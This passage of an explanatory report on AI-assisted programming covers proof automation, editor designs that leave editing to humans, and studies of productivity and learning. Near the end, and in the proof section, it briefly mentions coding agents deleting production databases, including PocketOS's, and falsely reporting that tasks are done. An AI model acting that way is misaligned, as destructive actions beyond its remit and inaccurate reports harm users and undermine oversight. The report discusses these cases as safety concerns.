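### Whether proof is cheap enough for ordinary software

The main argument for using proof more widely is that it now takes less time and money. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) says the engineers behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a famous proof, spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and programming. The post's author wrote a simple file decompressor in Lean and asked several models to prove the properties its decoding tables must have. That took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. In the security collection, one encryption component needed about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer who built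 something similar. Both examples are small or single cases, but the savings are too large to dismiss.

Agents can also handle proofs that few teams of people would attempt. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of human-written code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. It took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. A checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to read it. But two experts in the field designed the overall method, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, another proof language, reports that agents wrote a verified memory manager for the language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof.

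The strongest objection is that even experts find it hard to write complete specifications. The xv6 theorem describes what may appear on the screen after a user types a command, but it doesn't require anything to appear. An operating system that printed nothing would satisfy that part of the theorem, much as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does respond.

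Most software has no formal specification, and some requirements are hard to formalize. Philipp could not express "smooth" or "visually acceptable" as a provable property of the messaging client's screens. The shop's discount rule could be specified formally, but the specification would be nearly identical to the function. An agent that misunderstood the rule would write the same mistake in both, and the proof would succeed. Someone who knows the business would still have to read the specification.

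Proofs also rely on assumptions about the software around the proved code. Ten agents built and proved lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The proved code had no memory errors. But the part that opens archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file that listed an enormous data size could crash it. The same kind of file could also trigger a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

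Checkers have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a version of Lean accepting a short, invalid proof of the theorem because of a bug that its developers have since fixed. Philipp found that z3, the solver that Verus uses, sometimes gives wrong answers. His system therefore makes z3 supply evidence for each answer and has separate, verified programs check it. These programs confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages. Users still have to trust some software, but less than before.

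Proof is still useful despite these bugs, because tests also depend on compilers and runtimes and cover far fewer inputs. It already looks worthwhile for components with short, stable specifications, such as compression or encryption. It is harder to justify for a checkout page whose requirements change every week. A proof also covers only the finished program, so an agent can still delete a production database while writing code that meets its specification.

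## AI tools that leave the editing to the programmer

In all the designs described so far, a model writes the code and something else contains or checks it. In *Beyond agentic coding* (February 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, proposes that people keep editing code themselves, with AI tools that help them find, read and change it. Gonzalez generally favours AI but thinks current coding agents do more harm than good.

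### A conversation between the programmer and the code

Gonzalez judges a programming tool by whether it keeps the user in a state of unbroken concentration. The standards come from calm technology, a school of design that began at the research centre Xerox PARC in the 1990s:

- A tool should demand as little attention as possible.
- The user should be able to look through the tool at the thing they are working on.
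- The tool should help the user stay calm.

Many editors already have a feature that meets these standards. They show a variable's type in small grey text next to it, where a programmer can read or ignore it.

Chat-based agents do badly on all three. While an agent works, the user either waits or starts something else and stays ready for the agent's next question. The user works mostly in the conversation and only indirectly with the code, and English is a slow and imprecise way to describe an edit. To find out what has changed, the user has to ask. Gonzalez argues that programmers who work like this gradually lose their knowledge of the codebase.

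Gonzalez offers anecdotal evidence that job candidates who chose to use an agent in interviews did worse than those who didn't, but weaker candidates may have been more likely to use one. Gonzalez also cites two randomised trials, one about speed and one about learning.

### Five alternatives

Only the first of Gonzalez's alternatives is in wide use:

- **Next-edit suggestions.** After the programmer changes one line, the editor proposes the next change that should follow from it, possibly elsewhere in the file. If someone renames `total` in the online shop's code, the editor offers to rename it where the checkout page calls it. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both have this feature.
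- **Browsing by meaning.** The editor groups files by what they are for, so `pricing.py` and `invoices.py` might both appear under "discounts". Gonzalez has built a working prototype.
- **Splitting a change into commits.** A model divides a large change into smaller ones that a reviewer can read separately. A few early tools do this.
- **"Focus on…"** The programmer names a topic, and the editor hides all unrelated code. This is a sketch.
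- **"Edit as…"** The programmer edits code in a more familiar notation, and a model carries the changes back into the original. A Python programmer could edit a Haskell file as if it were Python. This is also a sketch.

The two sketches depend on a model getting something right that the programmer can't easily check. "Focus on…" would be misleading if it hid a line that mattered, and choosing the relevant lines is hard. When Agentless narrowed a codebase down to the lines it would edit, it kept all the right locations for only about half of the bugs. Newer models would do better. The programmer could also unfold the rest of the file, but would first have to suspect that something was missing. The problem is worse for "Edit as…", because someone who can't read Haskell can't tell whether the translation back into it is correct.

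### Whether a specification can replace the code

A programmer could also stop editing code and instead write specifications for an agent to implement. Gonzalez rejects this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), arguing that a document precise enough to produce a working program has to contain nearly everything the code would. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and invites people to have an agent build it in any language. The specification includes lists of database fields, formulas for retry delays and long passages of pseudocode.

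Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs. Even after it ran without error messages, it made no progress when asked to create an empty Git repository.

This is one attempt in a less common language, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. The specification is only a sixth the size of OpenAI's own implementation, so programmers would have much less to write if an agent could reliably fill in the rest. Gonzalez's better example may be YAML, a widely used format for settings files. It has a very detailed specification and conformance tests, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully follow the specification, though this is a problem for human programmers too.

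### Software that people and models can follow

Gonzalez wants to change the tools, but Daniel Jackson and Eagon Meng at MIT want to change the software. Their slides, *challenges of AI-based software development* (2026), contrast two ways to work with AI. The first, which Jackson and Meng call "automate the mess", accepts current practice and gives an agent unlimited context and power to find its way around. The second organises the software so that each call to a model needs only a small, well-chosen part of it.

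*What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) describes their design in full. They call ordinary software "illegible" because its code doesn't correspond directly to what users see it do. The code for a single feature, such as marking an article as a favourite, may be spread over several files that also do other things. Meng and Jackson instead build a program from concepts and synchronizations. A concept is an independent service with one purpose, such as checking passwords or storing comments. Concepts can't call each other or read each other's data. They are connected by synchronizations, which are short rules stating that when certain actions happen and certain conditions hold, other actions follow.

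In a notation like theirs, the shop's discount could look like this:

```
sync OrderDiscount
when  { Web/request: [ method: "checkout"; basket: ?basket ] }
where { Basket: { ?basket subtotal: ?subtotal }
        ?subtotal > 40 }
then  { Discount/apply: [ basket: ?basket; percent: 10 ] }
```

An agent that misunderstood the rule would have written a condition about the price of an item. Someone who runs the shop but doesn't program would have a fair chance of spotting that mistake here, and a much smaller chance in the one-line Python function. The program that carries out the rules also records which rule caused each action, so a programmer can trace a customer's wrong price to the rule behind it.

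Meng and Jackson tested the design on the server side of a small blogging application that programmers have built in more than a hundred other ways. They first wrote it by hand, then had a language model write it again. For each concept, they gave the model only a short prompt, which it turned into a specification and then into code. Nearly all of these steps worked on the first attempt. This was a much better result than Gonzalez got with Symphony, probably because each specification covered one small and familiar thing. The model can already write code that stores passwords in the usual way, for example, so the prompt doesn't have to explain how.

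The synchronizations took several rounds. At first, the one that allows only a comment's author to delete it was missing. The application's standard tests don't check this rule, and Meng and Jackson found the omission with their own tests. Legible software can still lack a rule, and a missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one.

They haven't compared their version systematically with the others, though they looked at three and found that all of them broke their own rules about which parts may depend on which. The bigger obstacle is that most programmers work on existing codebases, which somebody would have to reorganise before the design could help. The design could also be used when an agent does the editing, and would make the agent's work easier to read.

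### Speed: a slowdown in 2025, and what came after

Gonzalez's claim that agents don't make programmers faster relies on a METR trial from early 2025. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

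The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that it would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less time writing code and more time prompting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. This fits Gonzalez's complaint about broken concentration. However, developers spent only 4% of their time waiting for the model, and the researchers couldn't determine whether waiting contributed to the slowdown. The researchers had better evidence for other causes, such as unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions) and the developers' expertise, which left less for AI to add. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted being somewhat slower because the work was easier.

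The researchers warned against generalising the result to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models, and it is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took part again and finished their tasks 18% faster with AI, while 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero.

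The true gain was probably larger. According to METR, between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others refused to take part, though lower pay may also have put them off. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

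Agents have improved a great deal since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone used AI, so this measures how quickly the models are improving, not how much they help compared with working by hand.

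Developers report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People may be using AI for things that would take a long time by hand but aren't worth much, such as an interactive dashboard. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in 2025, reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR could look at the public work of two of the seven respondents with the most extreme answers, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

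Companies' output has also grown less than their programmers' activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms and traces part of a similar gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. This is a good argument for Gonzalez's idea of splitting large changes into readable commits, which would help reviewers whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

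Researchers still disagree about how large the overall effect is, partly because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 productivity measures across the literature and found that a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple statement for all settings. The claim that agents don't increase speed is the weakest part of Gonzalez's case, because it depends on tools that are almost two years old.

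### Understanding: what programmers learn

The evidence about learning is more favourable to Gonzalez. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance.

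The scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| What participants did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

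The seven who wrote their own code did about as well as the group without AI, as Gonzalez would expect. But the best scores came from two people who let the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more whichever approach they took.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people treat the paper as proof that AI makes programmers slower and dumber. The paper's evidence is narrower than that, because the participants used a chat assistant in a sidebar, not an agent, and took the quiz right after the task. An agent might weaken learning further, because it leaves the user less to do. The trial also tested beginners with a new library, while Gonzalez worries about experienced programmers losing touch with code they already know, which none of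 these studies measured.

Some projects require human editing. Willison quotes the instructions that SQLite, a widely used database engine, now provides for agents. SQLite doesn't accept code written by agents. If an outsider sends a concise, well-written pull request, SQLite's developers may study it as a proof of concept, but they then write the change themselves. This is slow, but it means the people who maintain the code have written it.

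### Agents in the background

An agent doesn't have to interrupt anyone if it works in the background and reports only when it has finished. Auto mode in Claude Code removes most approval prompts, and a user can start several agents and check the results later.

Some evidence suggests that this saves time. METR (2026) had a model estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff spent. The person with the largest saving averaged more than two main agents running at once, and the others averaged between one and one and a half. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. They are probably also too high because the method counted a ten-minute period as work only if the person typed a message in it, so half an hour of reading an agent's code could go uncounted.

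Background agents leave that reading to the programmer. They can resolve Gonzalez's objection about interruptions, but not the one about understanding, because a programmer who sees only the finished change has even less contact with the code as it is written.

### Safety

Gonzalez argues mostly from speed and understanding, but the proposal is also clearly safer. Like Agentless, an editor that suggests the next change or rearranges what is on the screen has no shell tool, so it couldn't have deleted PocketOS's database. If it ignores an instruction, the programmer can decline the bad suggestion. It also can't falsely report that a task is done, since the programmer decides when to stop.

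People also make mistakes, like the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand. A programmer who presses the Tab key for every suggestion may stop reading them, as users of agents stop reading approval prompts. But the suggestions are short and appear in code the programmer is already looking at. A mistake that gets through affects the files, where version control can usually undo it, and doesn't affect a live system until somebody deploys it.
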